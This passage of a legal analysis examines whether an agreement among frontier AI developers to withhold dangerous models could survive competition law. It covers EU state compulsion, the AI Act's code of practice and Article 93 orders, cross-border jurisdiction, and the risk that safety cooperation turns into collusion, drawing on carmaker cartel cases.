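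The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Changing the law without admitting it* (2024) argues that this was a real change. Previously, a rule that passed the *Wouters* test was not a restriction of competition, so courts didn't need to ask whether its object was to restrict competition. Now they have to ask that first, as Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* explains. If a court followed the Irish beef case and found that the developers' agreement restricts competition by object, it would not go on to weigh the public interest under *Wouters*.

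Even if the court found only a restrictive effect, the developers might not qualify for the exception. When the German court referred the *ROGON* case in 2023, it observed that the ECJ had applied the exception only to professional bodies with regulatory powers and to sports organisations. The four developers are commercial rivals with a private contract, and nobody has given them authority to regulate AI.

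As under US law, developers could avoid most of these difficulties by agreeing only on a public test, with each still free to release a model that failed it. The Commission gives a similar example in which cereal makers publish a common limit on excess packaging. It considers their agreement unlikely to harm competition much, because anyone may adopt the limit, nobody has to, and the makers exchange no sensitive information.

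## Do EU state compulsion or the AI Act's code of practice protect developers?

EU competition law does not hold a company liable for restricting competition if the law gave it no choice. This state compulsion defence would probably protect a developer that withdrew a model because the European Commission ordered it to. It would not protect the four developers' agreement, because no European law requires them to make one. Several frontier developers have signed a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, promising not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. But each signatory decides for itself which risks are unacceptable, so the code does not legally protect developers that decide together.

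### When the law leaves a company no choice

The leading case on the defence was about betting on French horse races. France had given one group of racing companies the exclusive right to take bets placed away from the racecourse. Ladbroke, a British bookmaker, complained to the Commission, which rejected much of the complaint in July 1993. In *Ladbroke Racing Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), the Court of First Instance annulled that decision because it thought the Commission should first have finished examining whether the French law was compatible with the EU treaties.

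The ECJ disagreed in 1997, holding that the Commission needs to ask only whether the law left companies room to act on their own initiative when it decides whether they have broken the competition rules. Companies are not liable if the law required the anticompetitive conduct or removed every possibility of competing, because the state then caused the restriction. If the law left them some room, they are liable for any anticompetitive conduct they chose themselves.

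The EU state compulsion defence is harder to satisfy than the American state-action doctrine, which can protect a restraint that a state authorises and supervises, even if the state forces no one to take part.

### The Italian match makers

In 1923 Italy created a consortium with the exclusive right to make and sell matches for the Italian market, and required match makers to join. The finance ministry set the price of matches, and a committee divided production among the members. An official chaired the committee, but the industry held four of its five votes.

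A German match maker later complained that it was struggling to sell in Italy, and the Italian competition authority opened an investigation in 1998. The authority concluded that the law itself violated EU rules and that membership in the consortium had been voluntary since 1994. It also found that the companies had added their own restrictions. For example, members traded production quotas, and the consortium agreed to buy matches from Swedish Match, a large European competitor, which then did not sell directly in Italy.

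The consortium replied that once a law imposes quotas, companies have nothing left to compete for, however the quotas are divided. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), the ECJ left the final answer to the Italian court but gave it several reasons to doubt this argument. Makers can compete in other ways when the state fixes the price. The law required the consortium to divide production but set no criteria. On the committee responsible for the division, the industry's representatives could outvote the official, and nothing in the law stopped them from considering only their own interests. Officials were supposed to approve the committee's decisions, but the ECJ said they had no effective means of controlling them. The investigation also suggested that a different committee, made up only of consortium members, was actually dividing the production.

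The ECJ also said that when an authority sets aside an anticompetitive law, companies whose conduct the law required are not liable to fines or to claims by other businesses for what they did before that decision. Once the decision is final, they can no longer rely on the law, and the authority can punish them if they continue. John Temple Lang, in an article summarised by European Sources Online, notes that companies have no duty to disobey the law in the meantime.

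If the law merely encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the companies are liable from the beginning. The authority can still fine them, but it must take the law into account when it sets the amount.

If EU officials praised the four developers' agreement and urged them to keep to it, the developers would still be liable, and they would be in a weaker position than companies encouraged by a law. They might get a smaller fine. The American oil companies got no such reduction for the encouragement they received in the 1930s. But the ECJ mentioned this leniency only for penalties, so a customer could presumably still claim its full loss.

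### Why a regulator's approval is not enough

Deutsche Telekom owned the telephone lines that its competitors needed to reach German homes. From 1998 it charged competitors more for access to these lines than it charged its own retail customers, so an equally efficient competitor could not match Deutsche Telekom's retail prices without losing money. The company argued that it was not responsible, because the German regulator had set the wholesale prices and partly regulated the retail ones.

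The Commission fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million anyway. The ECJ upheld the fine in *Deutsche Telekom AG v Commission* (2010) because the company had enough freedom to adjust its retail prices. The court accepted that the German regulator might have broken EU law too, but this did not reduce the company's freedom. The case was about abuse of a dominant position, which a different article of the treaty prohibits, but the ECJ applies the same test of responsibility to agreements.

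The European Commission welcomed the ECJ's judgment as confirming that national regulators' decisions do not shield dominant companies from competition law. O'Donoghue, a barrister who criticised the lower court's ruling in the case, thought that there would almost certainly have been no violation if Germany and its regulator had done their jobs properly, and that it was unfair to blame the company. The ECJ did not accept this complaint, though it is reasonable, since a company that follows its regulator's decisions has some reason to think it is safe.

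AI developers should expect the same treatment. Even if an official approves the test score above which developers will withhold a model, the choice is still theirs if they could lawfully have chosen a different score.

### Could a member state order the agreement?

An EU country could not give the four developers lasting protection by requiring their agreement by law. As the ECJ repeated in the match case, a country breaks EU law if it requires or favours agreements that violate Article 101, or reinforces their effects. It also may not hand its power over economic decisions to private companies. National courts and authorities must disregard a law that does any of this.

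If Ireland ordered the developers to carry out their agreement, they would be protected at first because Irish law would have forced them to act. But Ireland's competition authority would have a duty to set that law aside, and the protection would end when its decision became final, possibly while the developers were still holding back a model.

A country has more freedom if it makes the decision itself. In a 2002 case about Italian lawyers' fees, the lawyers' national council had drafted the fee scale, but a minister could have the draft amended before it took effect. The ECJ held that Italy had not handed the decision to the lawyers. By the same reasoning, the developers could propose a biological-weapons test to the Irish government, as long as a minister really decided what the test should be and when a model must stay off the market.

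Even so, this route looks unpromising for AI. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so a national scheme for the same models might conflict with the Act.

### Does an EU law count as compulsion?

The betting and match cases concerned national laws, but the AI Act is an EU regulation. The state compulsion defence should still apply, because a company that obeys an EU order is not acting on its own initiative either. The company also has at least as good a reason to rely on the law as the match manufacturers had.

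The ECJ has already examined European legislation in much the same way as national legislation. In 1975 it considered sugar producers who had shared out markets under a quota system that the European Community itself had created. The court asked how much competition the system had left, and found that some remained for the producers to restrict.

A developer that obeyed an EU order might be safer than the match makers, because only the EU courts can declare an EU measure invalid, whereas Italy's competition authority could set aside an Italian law itself. A German court hearing a customer's claim would therefore have to treat a Commission order as valid unless the EU courts had annulled it. No court appears to have considered the defence for an order under the AI Act.

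### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". This means a risk of significant effects on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health and security. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four main duties. They must:

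- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The duties in Article 55 are binding, but they do not set a test score or specify when a company must withhold a model. Developers can choose among many methods, so the duties do not compel them to adopt the same policy as their rivals.

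Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a provider can follow a code to show that it is meeting its duties until formal technical standards are ready. It may also use other means. The Paul, Weiss law firm memo *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* says that the current code creates no legally binding obligations.

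Article 93 is much closer to compulsion. The Commission may request that a provider reduce a systemic risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a court should treat the request as an order. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the enforcement powers, including recalls, took effect on 2 August 2026.

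### What the code's signatories promise

The Commission received the finished code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts had written it, with advice from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models with systemic risk. A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment before going ahead. It must also keep the model off the market, restrict access, withdraw the model or recall it, as necessary.

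This promise covers developing a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it. A signatory might therefore have to pause training, which goes further than the four developers' agreement.

However, each signatory sets its own thresholds. It must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It must justify these levels in a document it gives to the AI Office, and leave a safety margin in case, for example, its tests have underestimated the model's abilities. It may use other criteria instead of levels for some risks, but not for biological weapons. Two developers could still use different tests, or stop at different scores on the same test, and both keep their promise.

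The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta and DeepSeek, which have published the weights of some of their models, were not on the list. Companies' freedom to decline the code, or to sign only one chapter, is further evidence that it does not compel them.

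The code encourages some cooperation. Samwald and colleagues mention the advantages of sharing methods and equipment for testing models, and say that companies may make agreements to share information about risks. But these agreements must comply with "applicable Union law", which includes Article 101.

Since its enforcement powers began, the Commission does not appear to have explained how competition law applies to the code. Its September page about the code presents signing as a way to reduce paperwork and gain legal certainty under the AI Act, but does not mention competition law.

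### If each signatory decides alone

Suppose one of the four developers tests a new model, concludes that its biological risk is unacceptable and keeps it off the market. Two others later reach the same conclusion about their own models. Article 101 covers agreements and "concerted practices", which are looser forms of coordination. It does not cover separate decisions, so these developers do not need a defence.

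In the sugar case, the ECJ said that companies can adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do, but may not contact a competitor to influence its conduct or reveal their own plans. A developer can therefore read a rival's published safety policy and decide to be equally strict, but it should not contact the rival about this first.

A plaintiff might claim that the code is itself an agreement between competitors, since all the signatories have promised not to release models with unacceptable risks. The companies have a good answer, because independent experts wrote the code, each company sent its signature to the Commission, and each promised only to follow its own assessment, so it remains free to decide which risks are acceptable.

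The code also gives developers a safer way to report a dangerous model than telling their rivals. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that includes its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The report must also describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. Competitors would find this information useful, but the Act requires officials to keep it confidential. The AI Office could therefore learn that several companies had similar problems without the companies coordinating with each other.

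### If signatories agree on a threshold

Suppose the four developers agree that a score above 60 on their shared test is unacceptable. The compulsion defence would fail, even if they said they were only filling in a detail the code left open, because the code leaves that detail to each company and nothing in the AI Act requires them to choose a number together. Italian law gave the match makers a better claim by requiring them to divide production, but even they had trouble because it left the method to them.

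The developers would then have to rely on Article 101(3) and prove that their customers gain enough from the agreement. The code could help them show that they were pursuing a genuine safety aim. If they lost, they could ask for a lower fine, arguing that the EU had encouraged them to cooperate.

Agreeing on the number at an official meeting would not help much. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the signatories. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, discussed how information about how people use models could improve risk assessments, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A discussion of monitoring methods is unlikely to restrict competition. But if the companies used a meeting to settle on a common limit for releases, the official chairing it would protect them no better than the one on the Italian match committee.

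Some joint work falls between these extremes. Each signatory must estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones, and Samwald and colleagues allow it to consider combined forecasts made with other providers. A combined forecast from 20 companies would reveal little about any one of them. If only four took part, a developer could subtract its own answer from the average and learn roughly when its three rivals expected their next big advance. An independent body should collect such forecasts and publish only broad ranges.

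The Commission could make a common threshold compulsory by putting it in a binding rule, if it had the legal power to do so. Under Article 56 it can approve a code for general use throughout the EU, but approving the present code would not impose a common threshold, because the code lets each company set its own.

### If the Commission orders a withdrawal

The defence is strongest when the Commission uses Article 93. Suppose the Commission's experts find that a model already on sale gives substantial help with growing a pathogen, and the Commission orders the developer to withdraw it from the EU. If a business customer sued under competition law, the developer could answer that it had no choice and had made no agreement with a competitor. The Commission could give all four developers the same order, and none would be liable for obeying, even though customers would lose as much as under a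 private agreement.

The order protects only what it requires. If it required one of four developers to withhold its model, it would not protect an agreement by the other three to withhold theirs. If it covered only the EU and all four agreed to stop sales worldwide, they would be responsible for the restriction outside the EU. An order might also let developers choose between better filters, sales to verified customers only, and full withdrawal. Each would have to choose separately, because developers are responsible for decisions the order leaves to them, as Deutsche Telekom was for the prices it was free to change. If they agreed that none would return to the market before October, they would be adding their own restriction, as the match manufacturers allegedly did when they traded quotas.

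A developer can also offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding. The developer must then keep its promise, so the defence should cover what it does to comply. But if the four developers first agreed among themselves what to offer, a customer could sue over that agreement, because nobody forced them to make it.

Article 93 also differs from the developers' agreement in timing. The developers want to stop a dangerous model before anyone outside the company can use it. The Commission's powers to withdraw and recall models apply to those already on the market, and it is less clear whether its power to restrict a model's availability would let it block a first release.

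## Would immunity in one country hold in others?

Immunity from one country's competition law would not protect the four developers in another. Courts in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China apply their own law to foreign agreements that harm competition in their own markets. A company can sometimes be excused because a foreign government ordered its conduct, but rarely because the government only permitted it. Even within the United States, a federal exemption reliably protects against state antitrust claims only if Congress writes it to cover them.

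### Why competition law reaches foreign agreements

In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen US states and many private plaintiffs accused insurers of agreeing to cut back the liability cover they sold to businesses. Some defendants were London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, and they had allegedly agreed not to reinsure American policies that covered pollution. They replied that Britain regulated their market and allowed what they had done.

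The US Supreme Court voted five to four to let the claims against the reinsurers continue. It held that the Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States. Britain's permission made no difference, because they could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making the agreement. Justice Scalia, in dissent, would have given more weight to Britain's interest in regulating its own market.

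Congress had already limited the Sherman Act's reach abroad in the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. Apart from imports, the Sherman Act covers foreign trade only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American commerce and the plaintiff's claim arises from that effect. If the four developers withheld a model worldwide, a business in Ohio could therefore sue all of them in the United States, including a foreign developer that would have sold it access from servers abroad. A business in Germany would usually have to sue in Europe, because its loss would come from not getting the model in Germany.

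Under EU law, the European Commission could claim jurisdiction over an agreement to keep a new AI model from European customers, even if the developers had immunity elsewhere. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), Intel had paid the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to delay notebooks that used chips from Intel's rival AMD. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction because the deal concerned chips for computers made in China. The ECJ held that EU competition law applies when companies can foresee that their conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and that probable effects are enough. It also considered Intel's conduct as a whole, which was meant to keep these notebooks off every market, including Europe's. The court sent the case back for other reasons, but its test would easily cover an agreement to withhold an AI model from Europe.

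The ECJ considered an American antitrust exemption in 1988, in a case about wood pulp. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 lets American exporters form associations that would otherwise risk violating the Sherman Act. A group of pulp exporters argued that the EU should not punish what US law allowed. The court saw no contradiction between the two laws, because the American one did not require anyone to form a cartel. The four developers would get the same answer if they relied on a voluntary agreement under Section 708 or on the Schiff and Banks bill, since both leave a company free to refuse.

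### What the Chinese vitamin C makers gained from their government

American buyers sued several Chinese companies in 2005 for fixing the price of vitamin C sold to the United States. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Petition Challenges Second Circuit’s Comity Abstention Doctrine*, the companies did not deny it but argued that China had compelled them, and that the court should dismiss the case out of comity, which is courts' respect for other countries' laws and interests. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law required the companies to coordinate their prices. The trial judge let the case proceed. A jury found Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical and its parent company liable, and the court awarded about $147 million in treble damages.

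A US court will excuse anticompetitive conduct that a foreign government actually compelled. In a 1970 case, a federal court in Delaware held that oil companies had a complete defence because Venezuelan officials had forbidden them to sell crude oil to a particular American refiner. The vitamin C companies had less convincing evidence of compulsion. They had set prices at meetings of a trade chamber, and Chinese customs officials checked export contracts for the chamber's stamp. But China had told the World Trade Organization that it had stopped managing vitamin C exports in this way.

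An appeals court threw out the award in 2016 because it thought American judges had to accept a foreign government's reasonable account of its own law. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2018. According to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, the Court ruled that a judge should give a foreign government's account "respectful consideration" but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. A US government lawyer argued on the buyers' side, and the Chinese ministry sent a lawyer to support the companies.

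The companies still won in 2021, when the appeals court read the Chinese rules for itself and decided, with one judge dissenting, that they had required the companies to fix prices. The court then weighed ten factors and dismissed the case on grounds of comity. The buyers went back to the Supreme Court, objecting to the balancing test and to the appeals court's choice to consider only the "face" of the Chinese documents, not how officials enforced them. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 3 October 2022. This left the dismissal in place but was not a ruling that it was correct.

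*Divined Comity* (2023), an article in the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law, calls the result "a grave precedent" for Americans injured by foreign cartels. The concern is reasonable, because if judges look only at written rules, a government can protect its exporters with a rule it never enforces.

A Chinese AI developer that joined the four would therefore want a published rule requiring it to withhold dangerous models together with its competitors. Private encouragement from a ministry would be much weaker protection. Even a published rule might not be enough, because the 2021 decision binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The rule would also do almost nothing for the American developers in the agreement, because China cannot compel them to keep a model from customers in Ohio.

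### The British public-policy exclusion

The UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements that restrict competition in the UK. Since January 2025 it has also covered agreements that companies carry out abroad, if they are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the UK. Section 9 of the Act exempts agreements on essentially the same terms as Article 101(3) of the EU treaty. The British competition authority is more generous than the European Commission toward agreements to fight climate change. Its 2023 guidance lets companies count the benefits to all UK consumers, not just to buyers of the product. The developers would like the same treatment for a lower risk of biological attack, but the guidance limits this approach to climate change.

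Ministers can offer stronger protection under paragraph 7 of Schedule 3, which lets the Secretary of State exclude an agreement from the prohibition by order for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The companies do not have to show that their customers benefit, and customers cannot sue for breach of the prohibition because it no longer applies to the agreement. The order can cover one agreement or a whole class, and it can attach conditions. It can also provide that the prohibition never applied, which would protect developers that had already begun to hold back a model. Ministers can bring an order into force within days, although Parliament can annul it afterwards.

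Governments have used this power sparingly. Three orders between 2006 and 2008 covered the repair of warships, complex weapons and nuclear submarines. A 2012 order let oil companies share information during a fuel emergency. In 2020, during the pandemic, ministers excluded agreements among health-care providers, supermarkets, dairy companies and ferry operators serving the Isle of Wight. They did the same for carbon dioxide suppliers during a shortage in 2021.

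The supermarket order is a useful model for the developers. It let supermarkets agree to limit how much of a product each shopper could buy, but they could not share information about prices or costs and had to notify the government of their agreements. The dairy order is an even better precedent because it let competitors supply less. When cafés and restaurants closed, farmers had more milk than they could sell, so British ministers let the industry cooperate to cut production temporarily. Presidents, by contrast, have used Section 708 only to secure supplies.

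These orders dealt with obvious emergencies. A minister could probably justify one for a model that had failed a biological-weapons test, but would find it harder to justify one for a general slowdown in AI.

The developers would also have to avoid the separate cartel offence, which covers some agreements between competitors to limit supply and carries a prison sentence of up to five years for individuals. An order under paragraph 7 does not give an exemption from it. However, the offence does not apply if the developers arrange to publish the main details of the agreement in an official gazette before they carry it out, which they could do without revealing the test questions.

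### Does state antitrust law survive a federal exemption?

When Congress exempts companies from "the antitrust laws", it often uses the definition in the Clayton Act of 1914. As reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; short title*, this definition lists federal statutes, starting with the Sherman Act. An exemption that relied on this definition alone would leave the developers open to a lawsuit by Texas, for example, under Texas law. The developers could argue that a state may not punish what Congress has chosen to permit, but courts hesitate to displace state antitrust law without a clear sign that Congress wanted this. In a 1989 case about cement, the Supreme Court let states compensate buyers who had bought through a middleman, even though federal law generally did not.

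Section 708's definition of antitrust law also leaves out state law, but the defence it provides, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers actions under "any similar law of any State".

The U.S. Senate bill from Schiff and Banks is less clear, because it borrows a definition from the U.S. Code's *Definitions* that includes a state antitrust law "only to the extent that such law is consistent" with the federal ones. Texas might argue that its law is inconsistent with federal law because it prohibits a delay that the bill permits. On that reading, the exemption would not protect developers from any state antitrust law that prohibits what the bill permits.

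The developers have a better reading, which is that the definition compares state law with the Sherman Act and the other existing federal antitrust statutes, not with the new exemption. Most state antitrust statutes resemble the Sherman Act closely enough to meet the definition. The cement case also supports this reading, because the Court found that the states' laws on indirect buyers were consistent with the broad purposes of federal antitrust law. Even so, the bill omits another clause from the 2015 act, which overrides state laws that restrict the conduct the act authorises. Congress could prevent the argument by copying that clause into the bill.

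| Federal route | Treatment of state antitrust law | If Texas sued over the delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Business review letter** | No effect | The developers would have no defence from the letter |
| **1984 research statute** | Covers similar state laws, but excludes a promise not to sell | The statute would not help |
| **Section 708** | Extends the defence to similar state laws | The developers could use the defence |
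| **Schiff and Banks bill** | Covers state laws that are consistent with federal law | The developers could probably use the exemption |

### An agreement with French and Chinese developers

Suppose that two of the four developers are American, one is French and one is Chinese, and that all of them sell their models in every major market. They would need at least these protections:

1. In the United States, approval of a voluntary agreement under Section 708, or a notice under the Schiff and Banks bill if it becomes law.
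2. In the EU, good evidence that the agreement meets Article 101(3), and ideally a formal Commission decision that Article 101 does not apply.
3. In the UK, a public-policy order and a notice in an official gazette.
4. In China, an exemption from the Anti-Monopoly Law, which also covers foreign agreements that restrict competition in China. The law exempts some agreements that serve the public interest, such as disaster relief, and lets the State Council, China's cabinet, add other exemptions.

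Japan, South Korea, India and other countries have their own competition laws, and a customer in any country that had not approved the agreement could sue over its own loss. An ordinary export cartel could avoid this by leaving that country out of its agreement, but the four developers cannot, because someone there could use the dangerous model to make a weapon, or copy published weights and send them anywhere. They would need every important approval to be in force at the same time. If one expired, they could have to choose between breaking that country's law and releasing the model.

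The Schiff and Banks bill might not protect the Chinese developer. The bill covers agreements between "non-Federal entities", another term it takes from the 2015 act. The term excludes foreign powers, including companies that a foreign government directs and controls, so the developer would have to show an American court that it is independent of its government. If the exemption failed, it would have to rely on comity and stress that China had required its conduct. Both arguments can be true, since an independent company still has to obey the law, but a plaintiff would use each to undermine the other.

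The bill also counts China's development of AI as a risk if it poses a significant threat to US national security. If the American developers explained their safeguards to the Chinese one, the Attorney General could argue that they were increasing that risk and ask a court to stop them. Section 708 does not expressly exclude foreign companies, but a US official is very unlikely to invite a Chinese developer to a closed meeting about which questions make a model reveal how to grow a pathogen. An independent laboratory could reduce both problems by testing the models and telling each developer only whether its own had passed.

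Congress has twice protected private companies that carried out international arrangements. From the late 1960s, foreign steel makers limited their exports to the United States at the State Department's request. A consumer group challenged the arrangement, and in 1973 a federal judge said that the executive could not exempt it from antitrust law, although an appeals court later set that statement aside. On 3 January 1975, Congress removed liability under federal antitrust law and "any similar State law" (reproduced by LegalFix, 1975), but only for arrangements that had ended by 1 January. The steel makers therefore had no statutory protection while they were limiting their exports.

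The other example, oil, suits the developers better. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, a group of industrial countries promised to share oil in an emergency, which would require competing oil companies to coordinate their deliveries. Congress created a special route to antitrust immunity for this in 1975. Under the U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*, the energy secretary sets the procedures with the Attorney General's approval, after both consult the FTC and the Secretary of State. American immunity did not cover Europe, so the European Commission granted the companies a separate exemption in 1983. The governments had agreed on the plan first, and each then protected the companies under its own law. British ministers could follow this approach, since they can also exclude an agreement from competition law to avoid a conflict with the UK's international obligations.

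The United States and China have no comparable plan for AI. In September 2026 they agreed to begin a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government appears to have proposed using the talks to approve a joint restraint by AI companies or protect it from competition law.

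## What harm could an immunized agreement do?

An immunized agreement could raise prices if the developers' talks about safety led to talks about business. It could also make AI less safe, because companies that agree on a safety standard may stop trying to do better than it. Antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe have accused carmakers of holding back pollution controls in this way. Safeguards could reduce these dangers, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work.

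### From safety talks to price-fixing

Spillover collusion is unlawful coordination on prices, pay, customers or product plans that grows out of lawful cooperation. An exemption for delaying models would not normally protect such collusion, but it would bring competitors together regularly and give them a good excuse to exchange confidential information.

Suppose the four developers meet to choose the test score that will stop a release. To judge whether 60 is a sensible limit, they may discuss what their next models are likely to score and when those models will be ready. A developer that learns the size and dates of a rival's training run can estimate the rival's computing capacity. If the four also discuss safeguards, they may reveal what it costs to run a filter on every answer, which is part of the cost of serving a customer.

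This information can weaken competition even if nobody mentions prices. A developer that knows no rival will have a better model before October has less reason to cut its own prices in July. The other three can work this out too. If somebody later suggests holding prices steady, the four will already know enough about each other's plans and costs to agree on a price.

Price-fixing is easier to sustain when companies can detect cheating quickly. Companies that fix prices usually have trouble trusting each other, because each can gain by secretly offering discounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four developers earns $100 million a month while they all keep to a high price. One that secretly undercuts the others earns $300 million a month until they notice and start a price war, which leaves each developer with $20 million a month. If they take six months to notice, the cheat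 gains an extra $1.2 billion, and the price war must last 15 months to wipe out that gain. If they notice after one month, the cheat gains only $200 million, which a price war of two and a half months wipes out.

Safety monitoring could provide this faster detection. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors might need to know how much of a developer's computing power goes to training and how much to serving customers. If they shared this with the other developers, a sudden rise in customer use could expose a secret discount. The four developers' agreement is less risky because an inspector only has to check the test results and whether a withheld model is on sale.

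The developers also compete in several markets. They sell chatbots, coding tools and business access to their models, and they recruit from the same small group of researchers. A developer that cuts its price for coding tools risks retaliation from the others in all of these markets. That threat may let them collude in a market where they would have failed to if they competed only there.

### The American carmakers' smog agreement

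In July 1955, after scientists identified cars as a major source of smog, American carmakers agreed to share patents and technical data on pollution controls. They also agreed not to publish their findings or offer a new device to the public unless they all consented, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). TIME's *Autos* reported that the federal government had encouraged them to work on pollution together.

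In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of hindering pollution control since 1953. One example was a simple device, developed by General Motors, that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back into the engine instead of letting it escape. It cost buyers only $5 to $10. The carmakers fitted it to all their cars from the 1963 model year, but the department claimed they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also accused executives of lying when they said new exhaust controls for all 1966 models were technologically impossible. According to the department, the carmakers introduced the controls only because companies outside the industry had developed similar ones.

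Fifteen states later sued too. Their complaint, the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), alleged that the carmakers had agreed to install new equipment only on a common date and had tried to delay it at least three times. It also alleged that some had been willing to fit the crankcase device nationally for 1962 if the industry had not agreed otherwise. If this is true, the agreement held back companies that would have acted sooner on their own.

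The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage joint work on pollution. No court ever decided whether the allegations were true. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the carmakers settled the government's case in October 1969 without admitting liability, as *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) records.

States and cities then sued the carmakers for damages and to make them fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. An appeals court rejected the damages claims. In 1973 a trial judge dismissed the rest, although he assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed to delay the devices. He held that antitrust law could be used to restore competition but not to clean the air. He also said that the joint research had been "less than spectacular" and that individual companies had often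 used the agreement for selfish purposes.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety device, while the four developers would delay a dangerous product. But the developers must also agree on the safeguards for a withheld model. If one of them invents a better safeguard that is expensive to run, the other three may prefer not to require it. The agreement should never let them stop that developer from using it.

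### A European cartel about tank sizes

German carmakers admitted to a similar arrangement in 2021. Many diesel cars reduce harmful nitrogen oxide emissions by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better but needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about this system. According to the European Commission's announcement, reproduced in EACCNY's *Antitrust*, they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and they shared their estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Each could then be fairly sure that its rivals would not try to clean their exhaust much better than the law required, even though the technology was available. This conduct lasted from June 2009 to October 2014.

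The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had told the Commission about the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent because it had never punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It did not decide whether the cars met legal emission standards, and it found no sign that the companies had coordinated on the illegal software some carmakers used to cheat emission tests.

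BMW accepted the fine but played down the harm. *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, a BMW press release by Rebstock, says that the talks were meant to help create a network of AdBlue filling points and that the companies had discussed this aim openly with the oil industry. BMW also built larger tanks than the group had agreed on, and it says the Commission acknowledged this. The Commission had dropped its other allegations, including one about delaying filters for petrol cars. It treated the agreement as harmful by nature, so it did not have to show that the agreement made any car pollute more. The case is therefore better evidence that technical talks can remove the pressure to improve than of how much damage this does.

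The four developers could do the same thing with filters. Suppose they agree that a filter must block 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and each learns that the others plan to do no better. A developer that could block 99 per cent then has less reason to pay for the better filter. Their agreement should set only a minimum, and the developers should not tell each other whether they plan to exceed it.

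### What studies of joint research found

Economists have looked for collusion in a much larger group of companies, those that formed research joint ventures under the 1984 research statute. *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) uses information from the notices that companies file under the statute, covering 1985 to 1999 according to a library record of the article.

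The economists tested for collusion by looking at market shares. If a joint research venture lowers its members' costs, they can cut prices and win customers from companies outside the venture. If the members use the venture to raise prices together, they lose customers to those companies. A fall in the members' market share is therefore a sign of collusion. Because a company might join when it is already losing customers, the economists also adjusted for companies' choices about whether to join a venture and how much to spend on research.

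Duso and colleagues found that ventures among companies that do not compete make those companies more efficient. They also found that large networks of direct competitors, which form when the same companies belong to several ventures at once, tend to lead to collusion that harms consumers. This is a concern with frontier developers, because they compete directly and already meet elsewhere, for example under the White House Accord and in the EU taskforce on the code of practice.

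Sovinsky and Helland's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* uses a 1993 policy change to test whether companies join research ventures to collude. That year the Justice Department made it more attractive for cartel members to confess, which made collusion riskier. IPdigIT's *Is R&D cooperation a steppingstone to collusion* (2013) explains that this change should not have affected companies that joined ventures only for the research. If fewer companies joined afterwards, some of those that stayed out had probably been hoping to collude.

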